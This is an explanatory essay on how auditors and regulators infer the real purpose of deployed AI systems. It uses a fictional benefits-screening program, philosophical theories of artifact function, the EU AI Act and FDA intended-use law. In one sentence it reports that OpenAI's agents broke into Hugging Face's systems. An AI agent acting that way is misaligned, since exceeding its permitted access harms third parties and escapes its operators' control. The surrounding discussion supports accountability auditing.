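# Inferring the real purpose of a deployed AI system from its artifacts

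## What "purpose" can mean and what an auditor can see

Regulators ask about the purpose of an AI system to decide which rules apply to it. Courts ask when an agency may have misled the public, and people whom a program has turned down ask because they want to know what it was selecting for. One way to find out is an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a particular target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding somebody to account. Auditors work from artifacts, which are any records of the system they can examine, such as documentation, code, settings, training data, logs and internal papers. These records often conflict. Some of the conflicts are about facts, but a good deal of them arise because "purpose" can mean several different things.

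### One program, five questions

A fictional benefits office uses a program to select claims for checking. The program scores every claim, and the office stops payment on high-scoring claims until an investigator has looked at them. According to the manual, the program finds overpayments. Its developers trained it on old case files, counting a file as a hit only if the office had paid too much. They counted underpayments as misses, the same as correct payments. In the last quarter of a budget year, managers lowered the score at which payment stops. Later, an engineer proposed a fix that would have reduced the number of people whose payments were wrongly stopped, and the managers declined it.

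Anyone who asks what this program is for could be asking any of five things.

1. What does the operator say it is for? The manual settles this one. The stated purpose is finding overpayments.
2. What did the designers mean it to do? Their intended function may never have reached paper. Perhaps they wanted to catch errors in both directions and had too few files on underpayment to learn from. Perhaps underpayment never crossed their minds.
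3. What objective did the developers write into the code? The specified objective is narrower than the manual: predict whether a reviewer would record an excess payment. That is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, because reviewers find errors only where they look.
4. What does the finished program in fact pursue? Its effective objective is the quantity that best explains what it does, including on claims unlike the ones it learned from. If it stops people with irregular wages whether or not their payments were right, then "irregular wages" explains its behaviour better than "overpayment" does.
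5. Why does the office keep it? The selected function of a system is the effect for which somebody chose, copied or kept it. The lowered threshold and the declined fix both hint at money saved by stopping payments, though a shortage of engineers would explain the declined fix about as well.

All five answers can differ and still be true at once. A manager who insists that the program finds overpayments and a campaigner who insists that it exists to cut spending may not be contradicting each other, since the manager is answering the first question and the campaigner the fifth. "The real purpose" has no definite meaning until the speaker picks one of the five, and the choice depends on what the answer will be used for. An engineer repairing the program needs the third and fourth, while a legislator deciding whether to abolish it will probably care most about the fifth. People who ask for the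 "real" purpose often suspect that the stated one is a pretext meant to hide another, which is a claim about two answers together and about what somebody knew.

Even a frank witness can easily blur the questions, as the case of SABRE shows. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes this flight reservation system, which American Airlines began with IBM in 1951 and launched in 1960. It replaced telephone call centres where staff marked seats on charts with push-pins. SABRE later offered other airlines' flights too, and employees at American noticed that users tended to choose whatever flight came first on the screen. They began choosing sorting criteria, such as nonstop service and particular connecting points, that favoured American's own flights. When antitrust investigators looked into the system, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that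 preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created" it.

Crandall's testimony is about as good as evidence gets on the fifth question, why American kept and extended SABRE in its later form. He worded it as an answer to the second question, what the designers meant in 1951, but that account is hard to believe because the trick depended on a user habit that employees discovered only once people were using the system.

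### The working parts

The third and fourth questions need some vocabulary. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as the details of a claim, into an output, such as a score between 0 and 1. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on past cases, compares its output with the answer on file, called the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In the benefits program the label is "paid in excess" or "not paid in excess", and training cannot recover a distinction that the label leaves out.

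The loss is the formula that condenses all the errors into the single figure that training pushes down. Developers can add terms to it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this on purpose to manufacture models for a test. Their loss had roughly the form

loss = prediction error + α × (gap between two groups)²

where the gap is the difference in the average predicted probability for each group. A positive α penalises the gap, so training shrinks it. A negative α rewards the gap, so training widens it. They trained 150 models at each of eleven values of α between −0.8 and 0.8. Two offices could therefore publish the same manual and use the same labels, and one could still be training its program to treat two groups alike while the other trained its program to pull them apart. The only written trace would be a minus sign in the training code.

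Some systems learn without labelled answers. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. A developer who gave the benefits program one point per pound recovered would be specifying an objective, just as one who labelled the files would.

Other settings apply after training. A threshold is the score at which the system acts, here by stopping a payment. A ranking weight sets how much a prediction counts in a system that puts items in order, such as a social media feed. The feed's model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or repost each item. The software then multiplies each prediction by its weight and uses the total to place the item, as in the recommendation code of the platform X that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited. (Engineers also use "weights" for the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "access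 to the weights" nearly always means those.) A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of every user's message to a language model, with instructions such as to discuss only benefits and keep answers short.

A system's configuration consists of values like these that are stored outside the code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, warns that a new system prompt, a relaxed filter or a different threshold can change behaviour substantially while the model stays the same. An auditor who tested the benefits program in spring would have missed the threshold that managers lowered in the last quarter.

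Operators often choose between settings by running an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, give each group a different version, and keep the version that does better on some measure. An auditor is interested in the measure because it shows what the operator was selecting for.

### Which artifact answers which question

| Artifact | In the benefits office | Question it bears on most directly |
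|---|---|---|
| Documentation: manuals, public notices | The manual | What the operator says |
| Design papers, early correspondence, designers' recollections | A memo on why the label ignores underpayments, if one exists | What the designers meant |
| Code, labels, loss, rewards | The rule that only excess payments count | What objective the developers wrote in |
| Configuration: thresholds, ranking weights, system prompts | The score at which payment stops | How the office applies that objective |
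| Behaviour: outputs, logs, responses to test cases | Which claims the program stops | What the finished program pursues |
| Internal decisions: change records, A/B results, budget papers, rejected proposals | The declined fix | Why the office keeps it |

The table is a starting point, since one artifact can bear on several questions. The threshold's value shows how the program runs, and the date managers changed it is a clue to why they value the program. The labels in a record can also be misleading. Bekavac and Mayer point to Meta's AI agent Muse, which is told that certain web addresses are off limits because they are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Its name is poor evidence of the criteria used to compile it, and the same caution applies to a column headed "fraud" or "error" in the benefits office's files.

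### What auditors get to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Outsiders usually start with black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and allows further training. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding material, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

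*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently. It includes source code and training procedure but says the training data is typically left out. An auditor who never saw a label may therefore describe their work as a white-box audit. In the benefits office, that auditor could know every number inside the model and still not know that underpayments count as misses.

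Bekavac and Mayer describe a halfway case in which outsiders receive part of the source code but no model weights, no production settings and no engineers to question. The outsiders might learn that the benefits program has a threshold without learning its value.

How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do the auditing and varied how far into a model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups. The deeper view was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The audited models were small classifiers built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a benefits office,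 but the general lesson probably does. With enough stopped claims, an outsider could work out whether the program falls harder on one group. To check that the office has honestly reported what the program did, the outsider would probably need to see inside it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it, and time to work as separate things that a company can grant or withhold. In practice, an auditor may get one without another. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

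The second and fifth questions depend mostly on papers and people. Safety inspectors have long worked this way: Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, describes how they compare what a business does with what it says it does and with what the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance that show what each step inward buys:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks with query access and a limited set of internal documents. They take the company largely at its word and cannot detect a gap between its documentation and its practice.
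- The second adds decision records and interviews with staff across several functions. Auditors can now find such gaps in the areas they sample, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.
- The third opens all the models and gives continuous access to the relevant internal communications, which should expose most concealment.
- The fourth aims to catch determined deception. The proposal judged it infeasible as of January 2026.

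The scheme concerns safety practices at AI companies, but it applies reasonably well to the benefits office too. Someone who wants to know why the office declined the fix needs at least the second level, or the third if they suspect the stated reason is a pretext.

Few auditors have that much access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users see only outputs.

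### The standard audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues proposed modeling algorithm audits on an older discrimination experiment, in which researchers send employers matching résumés under different names and count the replies. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) sorts the resulting methods into five types. In a code audit, researchers obtain and read the code. In a direct scrape, they collect outputs through systematic queries. Sock-puppet audits use programs that pose as users. Carrier-puppet audits do the same but can affect real people, for example by placing actual advertisements. In crowdsourced audits, researchers hire ordinary users to test the system.

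Four of the five look only at outputs. An auditor can use outputs to check behaviour against a stated purpose or, when there is no testable statement, to infer the effective objective. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) illustrates both uses with a flight search site. If the site declares that it ranks flights by cost, the auditor can test the rule that no flight may appear above a cheaper one, and a single counterexample refutes it. If N queries turn up no counterexample, the auditor can only estimate that violations occur less often than about once in N queries (the usual 95 per cent bound is looser, about 3/N). If the site says only that it ranks by "relevance", there is no rule to test, so the auditor has to collect many rankings, build a model that imitates them, and study which factors drive it.

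Most of these designs fit the benefits program badly. It has no public page to scrape, and using a sock puppet would mean filing a false benefit claim. Claimants could crowdsource evidence by pooling their decision letters, but the letters would show who lost payments and little about why. Bekavac and Mayer also criticize output-based methods in general because they can establish that a system behaves in a certain way, but not why.

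Researchers audit online platforms almost entirely without reading their source code. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audit studies of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 87 scraped platforms without imitating any particular kind of user, 48 scraped them while imitating particular users, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten, all on advertising, used a platform's own functions, and three were experiments by the platforms themselves. The only study that read source code examined mobile news apps whose code was already public. Urman and colleagues attribute the scarcity of such studies to the secrecy of commercial platforms.

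The count covers only systems that the public can use directly, so it would have left out the benefits program and most others like it. Bandy's earlier review of 62 studies included systems used in policing, education and criminal justice, and also found code auditing underexplored.

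## Purpose as what the designers intended

People who say that the benefits program is "supposed to" find overpayments are usually talking about what its designers meant it to do. A long line of philosophers holds that this is what the function of any made object is. (They call made objects "artifacts". Here that word stays with the records an auditor reads.)

### From bare intention to the use plan

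Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argued that the function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Wings are for flying because of a long history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* reports that Neander held that a designer who picks a thing for some effect gives it that function at once, without such a history, as long as the designer "believes or hopes" the effect will follow. For example, someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function.

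Her full definition is broader. *Function and forethought in design* (Bamford, 2021) quotes it as the purpose for which an agent designed, made, put in place or retained the thing. Because it includes "retained", the definition covers the intentions of managers who kept a program but had no part in building it, so an auditor who uses it has to say whose intention they mean.

The philosopher John Searle calls functions of this sort "agentive", because they depend on the purposes of agents. Some also depend on collective acceptance, as money does. The benefits program does too, to some extent, because a score of 0.8 can stop a payment only if the office has agreed to treat a high score as grounds for stopping one.

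A bare hope is a weak foundation for a function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks, and whose intention plainly does not make the result a spacecraft. The ICE theory (for intention, causal role and evolution) ties intention to evidence. Its central idea is the use plan, a series of considered actions that somebody takes to reach a goal and that involve handling some object. Making coffee is an example: put water in the pot, fill the filter with grounds, and so on. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, set out when a person may justifiably ascribe a function to an object, relative to such a plan. For a developer of the benefits program, the conditions come out roughly like this:

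- **Intention.** She believes that the program can pick out overpaid claims. She also believes that the plan (score the claims, hold the high ones, send an investigator) reaches its goal partly because the program can do this.
- **Causal role.** She can justify both beliefs, perhaps with test results on old files.
- **Evolution.** She has passed the plan on to the office and vouched for those beliefs. An investigator can meet this condition from the receiving end, by having been given the plan and the designer's word.

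The plan distinguishes an object's function from everything else it does. The plan for a car relies on the car's capacity to carry people, not on its noise or exhaust.

If a manager privately wants the program to scare people off claiming but tells nobody, a strict reading of the communication condition oddly implies that this is not one of the program's functions. The theory therefore works better when people are open about what they want a system to do than when they hide it.

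Bamford thinks use plans are too narrow in any case. A prison may be meant to look forbidding to people who never enter it, and a theatre audience feels the effect of the lighting without following a use plan. Claimants are in much the same position because they never touch the program, so an auditor who studied only the office's procedures could miss an effect that the designers intended the program to have on them.

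### The argument and where it gives way

The argument for putting intention first is that people make objects to produce some effect, and a prototype that fails to produce it still has a function. The designers' intention, rather than the object's performance, must therefore determine its function.

The claim that someone always wanted an effect has exceptions. In *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, Juvshik points to artists who make a thing and intend it to serve no purpose. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga notes that a totem pole can reinforce a group's identity without anyone intending it, and that this effect can be part of why people keep making totem poles. Purposeless art matters little to someone auditing office software, since somebody had to approve the software's budget. Unintended effects are more of a problem, because a program could stay in use for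 years because of a saving that no designer ever discussed.

Some philosophers, including Beth Preston, deny that a prototype that does not work has any function. Bamford replies that testing would then make no sense. Engineers in a crash laboratory test whether each airbag trigger does what they meant it to do, and they could not set up the test without knowing what a trigger is for. That seems right about the engineers, but a sceptic can still say that they had a purpose and the trigger did not have one yet. The dispute matters little for an audit, because both sides agree about what the engineers wanted.

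Failed prototypes don't fully support this conclusion, though. They show that a thing can have a function without performing it, but not that intention always supplies the function or that any intention is enough. Juvshik mentions a person who pushes dirt into a pile and claims to have made a chair. Artiga imagines someone deciding from their living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest, and concludes that an intention counts only if the person has some control over the object.

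On Artiga's own theory, an artifact can get its function from either an intention or a history of copying, and the clearest cases have both. For example, the designers, makers and users of hammers all want them to drive nails, and people copy hammers because they drive nails. The designers, makers and users of the benefits program may want different things from it, which is why its purpose is in question.

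### Talismans, second uses and shared projects

An amulet cannot ward off the evil eye, but it would be strange to deny that this is its function. Preston calls this a phantom function. Bamford adds the example of lotions once sold for male baldness. They neither grew hair nor made men taller, but only the first counts as a failure, because only hair growth was intended. Under ICE, a seller who knows that the lotion is useless cannot justify ascribing the function of growing hair to it, while a customer who trusts the label perhaps can.

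Software could have phantom functions too. Suppose a vendor sells a program meant to detect dishonest claimants from their typing speed, but typing speed carries no information about honesty. The auditor should record that the vendor meant the program to detect dishonesty and that it cannot, but should not treat that failure alone as evidence of a hidden purpose.

Reuse can cast doubt on the idea that an artifact's purpose is what its designers intended. In nineteenth-century New York, tenants stored goods, dried washing and slept on their fire escapes, often blocking the way out. Bamford argues that escape remained the function, because building regulations explain why the structures were there. But *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Daniel Dennett's example of someone who buys an old flat-iron to use as a doorstop, in which case the designer's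 wishes no longer seem to matter.

ICE covers both cases because users can devise their own plans. Houkes and Vermaas point out that an aspirin tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under another. Some plans also have social standing, typically because recognised designers drew them up, and proper use means following one of these plans. But a new plan needs a new justification. If a housing department borrowed the benefits program's score to rank applicants for flats, the old tests on overpayments would give no reason to think the score worked for ranking them.

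The idea is hardest to apply to large software projects, because there may be no single designer to ask. The data team might want accurate predictions, while the fraud unit wants to recover money and the finance department wants a smaller bill. Designers can sometimes reconcile such aims. Bamford describes a married couple who disagreed about whether the husband should work in the living room of their new house. Their architects gave him a low-walled workstation on a level just above it, so he kept the view and she did not have to look at his mess.

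A software project may never have a moment like that. Houkes and Vermaas concede that devices with many features, such as mobile phones, may belong to many definite plans or not clearly to any. An auditor will probably learn more by asking about one component at a time, such as who chose the label, who chose the threshold, and what each person wanted from their choice. If the answers conflict, the program had several intended functions, and further reading may not reconcile them.

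### When nobody designed the mechanism

Builders have never fully controlled what they build. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Steven Vogel, who argues that all construction relies on processes the builder did not design, "black boxes all the way down". Still, the builder of an early steam engine could say what the piston was for. The developers of the benefits program chose the case files, the label and the loss, but training determined how the program used the information in those files. If the program came to rely on irregular wages, it did so without any developer choosing that feature for that purpose.

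The theory can account for part of this. De Ridder separates what entitles people to ascribe a function to an object from how the object performs it. Many drivers know what a car is for but cannot explain its engine. Similarly, developers can use test results alone to say what a trained program is for. But De Ridder also observes that engineers work out how something has failed by comparing it with how it was supposed to work. A trained model has an intended output but no intended mechanism, so an auditor may be able to show that it fails at its job without being able to identify a broken part.

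Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that human goals belong in any account of what an AI system does, however much the system learned on its own. Her main example is a mental health monitoring app that overestimates the user's risk of self-harm when its information is ambiguous. She argues that the designers' goal of getting people to seek help explains why this makes sense, while the workings of the software do not.

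Her argument starts from engineers' definition of the more advanced kinds of autonomy as pursuing goals or even setting them. She argues that people set these goals through the research and design of the system, and that any goals the machine sets for itself are sub-goals that serve theirs. A system can therefore be an agent in the minimal sense of acting by itself according to some goal, even though the goal belongs to people. If an account of the system leaves those people out, a harmful outcome can look like nobody's responsibility.

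Popa presents opponents who disagree with her for different reasons. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an artificial agent by its interaction with its environment, its independence and its ability to learn, without mentioning goals. Andreas Matthias argues that once a machine's behaviour depends more on what it encounters in operation than on its initial state, its makers cannot fairly be held responsible for everything it does. Philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein would say that she concedes too much, because AI systems are tools with no agency at all.

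She answers Matthias that the goal provides a standard even when nobody could follow each operation. If the app classifies a patient as recovered too early, it has failed at monitoring, whatever it learned.

That answer works well for judging a system but does much less to explain one. Popa supposes that the designers chose to err on the side of caution. If the app had instead learned to detect crises too often because its training records contained too many of them, it would behave the same way, and the designers' goal would explain none of that behavior. Popa also accepts that developers may pursue goals other than the ones in their design plans. She wants regulators to note the discrepancy, but leaves the practical side to further work.

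### Malfunction or a different function

An object malfunctions when it cannot do what it is for. De Ridder noticed that the 2004 wording of the ICE conditions did not handle such cases well. Suppose a practical joker removes the microphone from a phone. The owner, unaware, still believes that the phone can carry her voice and justifiably ascribes that function to it. Once she finds out, she loses the belief, and the phone seems to lose its function. De Ridder revises the conditions so that she can instead believe that the phone *should* have the capacity, either because it would have worked without the interference or because of what its designers said about it. Only the second reason can apply to a prototype that never worked.

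This "should" separates a malfunction from a different function. Vermaas and colleagues describe an accident in which a spark from an electrical switch made a gas tank explode. Investigators might say that the switch functioned as a detonator, but this would only describe its causal role in the accident and wouldn't imply that anyone wanted it to detonate anything.

The benefits program stops correct payments to people with irregular wages. If its developers meant it to find overpayments, these stops are errors, and better data or a different label might fix them. But if someone meant to make claiming harder for casual workers, the stops are successes, and that person will resist any fix that makes the program more accurate. Because the outputs are the same in both cases, an auditor who ignores intent could send engineers to fix a deliberate policy, or accuse a department of deliberately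 making claims harder when the program has a bug.

A company can also keep excusing a harmful effect as a malfunction indefinitely, but Artiga offers a useful limit. If a gardener knows that the neighbour is allergic to some plants and deliberately leaves them uncut, the plants acquire the function of annoying the neighbour. By the same reasoning, if the managers declined the fix for the sake of the money, the wrongful stops acquired a function. If they declined it because they were short of engineers, the stops were a fault they tolerated. The managers knew about the stops in both cases, so the auditor needs to find out why they declined the fix.

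### Records of what designers wanted

A system's behaviour can fit a purpose well and still be a poor guide to what its designers intended. Vermaas and colleagues recount a dispute over Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper. The vessels can work as electric cells, so some people call them batteries. According to a rival account, they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. That account depends on what the Babylonians believed, which nobody could learn by testing the vessels. For software, the evidence of what the makers believed and wanted is mainly in design papers, tickets and early evaluations.

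Design papers are the most direct evidence of what the designers intended. Bamford thinks designers' intentions rest, or ought to rest, on the brief, which sets out what the object must do and under what conditions. Designers also have to plan for effects they do not want. For example, they may choose harder-wearing train seats because passengers will put their feet on them. So if a paper lists wrongly stopped payments as a risk and proposes a safeguard, that is decent evidence that the designers did not want payments to be wrongly stopped. It is harder to interpret a paper that does not mention an effect, since a brief may be vague, incomplete or largely implied. People also write these papers to win approval, which gives them a reason to state respectable aims.

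De Ridder argues that outsiders can normally trust what designers say a thing is for, provided that the designers understand their products, build them skilfully and tell the truth. The developers of a trained model may tell the truth without understanding how the model works. Their statements are then good evidence of what they wanted the model to do, but weaker evidence of what it actually does.

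Tickets are the entries in which engineers log faults and request changes. Engineers write them at the time of the decision and seldom expect outsiders to read them, so tickets can record a motive that the design papers leave out. A ticket closed with the words "works as intended" is direct evidence about whether a behavior is a malfunction. But the person who closed it may have joined years after the design, or may just have been clearing a backlog. The number of tickets can mislead too, because fifty requests to stop payments sooner might all come from one manager.

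Early evaluations show what the team counted as success. If the developers measured how much overpaid money the program found, but never how many correct payments it stopped, that is only a hint of what they cared about, because teams measure what their data allows and the office may have lacked records of payments stopped by mistake. Teams also don't always choose the version that performs best. Bamford notes that an airbag trigger can perform best in the laboratory and still be rejected for one that is cheaper to install. An auditor who finds that the office adopted its second most accurate version knows that something besides accuracy mattered, but would have to ask whoever made the choice what it was.

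## Intended purpose as regulators define it

Regulators rarely get to question the people who chose a label or a threshold, and developers have a reason not to answer frankly if they expect stricter rules to follow. The European Union and the United States both have rules for inferring intention from things an outsider can inspect. The EU's rule relies mainly on what a company tells its customers. The American rule for drugs and medical devices also covers how the company built the product and sells it.

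### The European definition

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. For many systems, the category depends on the use intended by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk. The provider may still sell it but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

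Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in the information the provider supplies in instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Intentions the provider kept private don't count, and on the face of it neither do internal budget papers. In the benefits office, the declined fix might help an auditor work out why managers kept the program, but it would not affect the program's intended purpose under this definition.

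The legal term is therefore closer to stated purpose than to intended function, but unlike with an ordinary stated purpose, the provider cannot choose which of its statements is authoritative. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how this applies to systems with many uses. They add contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials that a regulator should read together. If these materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the regulator should treat its intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

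A provider cannot rely on a sentence in the terms of service to exclude a use that its examples or product positioning promote. The Commission says that "merely asserting" such an exclusion is not enough. This follows fairly naturally from the definition of intended purpose, which treats sales materials and instructions alike. Customers may well choose a product because of the demonstration and never read the terms. The provider has to describe an exclusion clearly, concretely and consistently everywhere for it to work.

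The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside a system's intended purpose. Yet in the draft, the Commission also treats foreseeability as a reason to include a use in the intended purpose. These positions are consistent only if a foreseeable use counts as intended unless the provider's materials consistently rule it out. A system could therefore have an intended purpose that nobody at the company had in mind.

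The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads the passage as a presumption against broadly marketed general-purpose tools. The firm had taken the view that users define the purpose of such a tool by choosing what to do with it. Under the draft, more of the responsibility for that purpose could fall on the provider.

Three other points in the draft limit what a provider can argue:

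- It makes no difference whether a listed use is the system's only purpose or one of several.
- The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.
- Putting a human reviewer in the loop does not change the purpose.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the passage on disclaimers could still change.

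### "The objective, or the effect"

A provider has to classify a system before it reaches the market, when there are no effects on users to examine. The AI Act's outright bans also apply to systems already in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, which has been banned since February 2025.

The EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, according to *"Intended Purpose" vs. "Effect" Under the EU AI Act*, AI Law Decoded's commentary for companies that use AI. The ban applies only if the techniques distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

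The "or" means an authority can show either that the company aimed at the distortion or that the distortion happened. If it shows that the distortion happened, a manual describing a harmless purpose is no defence. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, adds that the company need not have intended significant harm. AI Law Decoded gives the hypothetical example of a recruitment system that presents information in a way that pushes candidates into accepting poor contract terms. The system could fall under the ban even though nobody designed it to exploit anyone.

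The commentary goes slightly too far in concluding that intent is irrelevant to this ban. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive ones, and a company could argue about what "purposefully" requires. Still, an authority would need very different evidence than in a dispute over classification, where it would start with the brochures and instructions. To show a manipulative effect, it would need logs, complaints or experiments on how people behave.

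### Objective intent in American medical law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a regulation on intended use since 1952. Intended use helps to determine whether the agency regulates an article at all, as the industry lawyer Shapiro (2021), in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, explains. The version for medical devices is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021). It defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. ("Objective" is an adjective here and means roughly "visible from outside". In the European ban it is a noun and means an aim.)

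The FDA can show this intent from what the firm and its representatives say, including in labels, advertising and conversation. It can also use the product's design or composition. For example, a stent, a small tube that holds open a passage in the body, might be sized for a use other than the one the firm names. The agency can also look at the circumstances of distribution, such as where the firm sells the product and to whom.

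The FDA last revised the rule in 2021, after a dispute about how much of this evidence should count. Some commenters wanted to count only promotional claims made in the marketplace. The agency rejected the idea in the Federal Register (2021), partly because the statute refers to what is "intended", not what is "claimed". That argument came from four dissenting Supreme Court justices, and the majority had left the question open.

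It argued more convincingly, on practical grounds, that if only claims counted, a firm could escape regulation by making no claims or false ones. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense or potpourri labeled "not for human consumption", though its owners and staff knew that customers bought it as a drug. The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and the jury convicted the owners and staff. In another case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. The court noted that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and that the cornstarch in storage was a type used only with medical gloves.

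A missing label can even count against the seller. In a case about balloons of nitrous oxide sold in the car park at a rock concert, the court reasoned that buyers could learn what they needed to know from the setting, so the lack of labelling might strengthen the evidence that the sellers intended the gas as a drug.

Critics suggested that the government could deal with such products under other laws, or watch for harm after sale. The FDA replied that those powers leave gaps, and that Congress had wanted review before sale because enforcement afterward comes too late for some patients. It cited a man who imported a cough-suppressant ingredient and sold it for recreational use. Five of his customers died in the four months his company operated.

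These cases make it hard to defend a rule based on claims alone, though the FDA chose flagrant examples to defend its own powers. Many of the products also had a physical effect that revealed what the sellers intended. The agency accepts that claims may matter more for something like honey, which counted as a drug in one case because the seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. A general chatbot is more like honey, because it can do so many things that its design alone doesn't show which of them is intended.

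Commenters worried that counting design as evidence would discourage products with several uses. The FDA replied that when it reviews software, for example, it may disregard a function that the firm has built in but locked, and the firm must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. When the FDA reviews some devices before sale, the statute makes it judge intended use from the proposed labelling. Shapiro thinks it would therefore be contradictory for the agency to clear a design and later treat the same design as evidence of an unapproved use.

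### Knowing about a use and intending it

The longest part of the dispute concerned off-label use, which is doctors' generally lawful use of an approved product for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Under the old rule, a manufacturer that knew of such a use had to supply labelling for it, which seemed to make the firm responsible for its customers' decisions. The FDA proposed deleting this provision in 2015, issued a rule in 2017 that kept a version of it, and then delayed that rule after a petition and further criticism.

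Under the 2021 rule, the FDA will not regard a firm as intending a new use of an authorised device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. Shapiro had wanted the agency to drop "solely", so that knowledge of off-label use could never count as evidence of intent. The FDA kept the word because it wants to be able to combine such knowledge with other evidence.

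That seems a sensible compromise. A manufacturer can know what doctors do with its device without wanting them to do it, but if it has also sized the device for that use, its knowledge suggests that it intends the use. The limit is narrow, however, because it protects only products that already have at least one lawful medical use, and it would not have helped the shop in Duluth.

### A chatbot that screens CVs

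Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot to employers. In sales demonstrations, its staff upload fifty CVs and ask the chatbot for the five best candidates. The terms of service forbid customers from using the chatbot in hiring.

Under the AI Act, the first step is to check whether the annex lists the use. It lists this one, naming systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The Commission's examples include a tool that ranks the "top 5 candidates" for recruiters who remain free to overrule it. That tool is high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision.

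The demonstrations are promotional material, and they show the chatbot being used for hiring, which the terms forbid. Under the draft's reasoning, hiring is part of the chatbot's intended purpose despite that prohibition.

The company could then try to claim one of the Act's exemptions, which include narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. This might succeed if the demonstration had only shown the chatbot converting CVs into a standard format. But picking the best five applicants requires evaluating each one. It would almost certainly also count as profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as likely performance at work, and no system that profiles people can use the exemptions. The company would therefore have to treat the chatbot as high-risk, even if every customer so far had obeyed the clause.

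Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

- If the company dropped the demonstrations and excluded hiring clearly in all its materials, hiring would probably fall outside the intended purpose. An employer that used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway could take on the provider's legal duties itself, because it would have changed the purpose.
- If the company dropped both the demonstrations and the clause, and advertised the chatbot for any office task, hiring would probably fall inside. Saying nothing about hiring is riskier for the company than excluding it consistently.

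The FDA has no authority over hiring software, so the American half of the comparison uses a hypothetical hiring regulator with a rule worded like the FDA's. The demonstrations would again be strong evidence because they are statements by the firm's representatives. The clause would resemble the "not for human consumption" label on a packet of synthetic marijuana. But this regulator could also consider a built-in template for scoring applicants, sales concentrated among recruitment agencies, or an internal memo about winning customers in human resources. The FDA has relied on memos and training sessions in similar cases.

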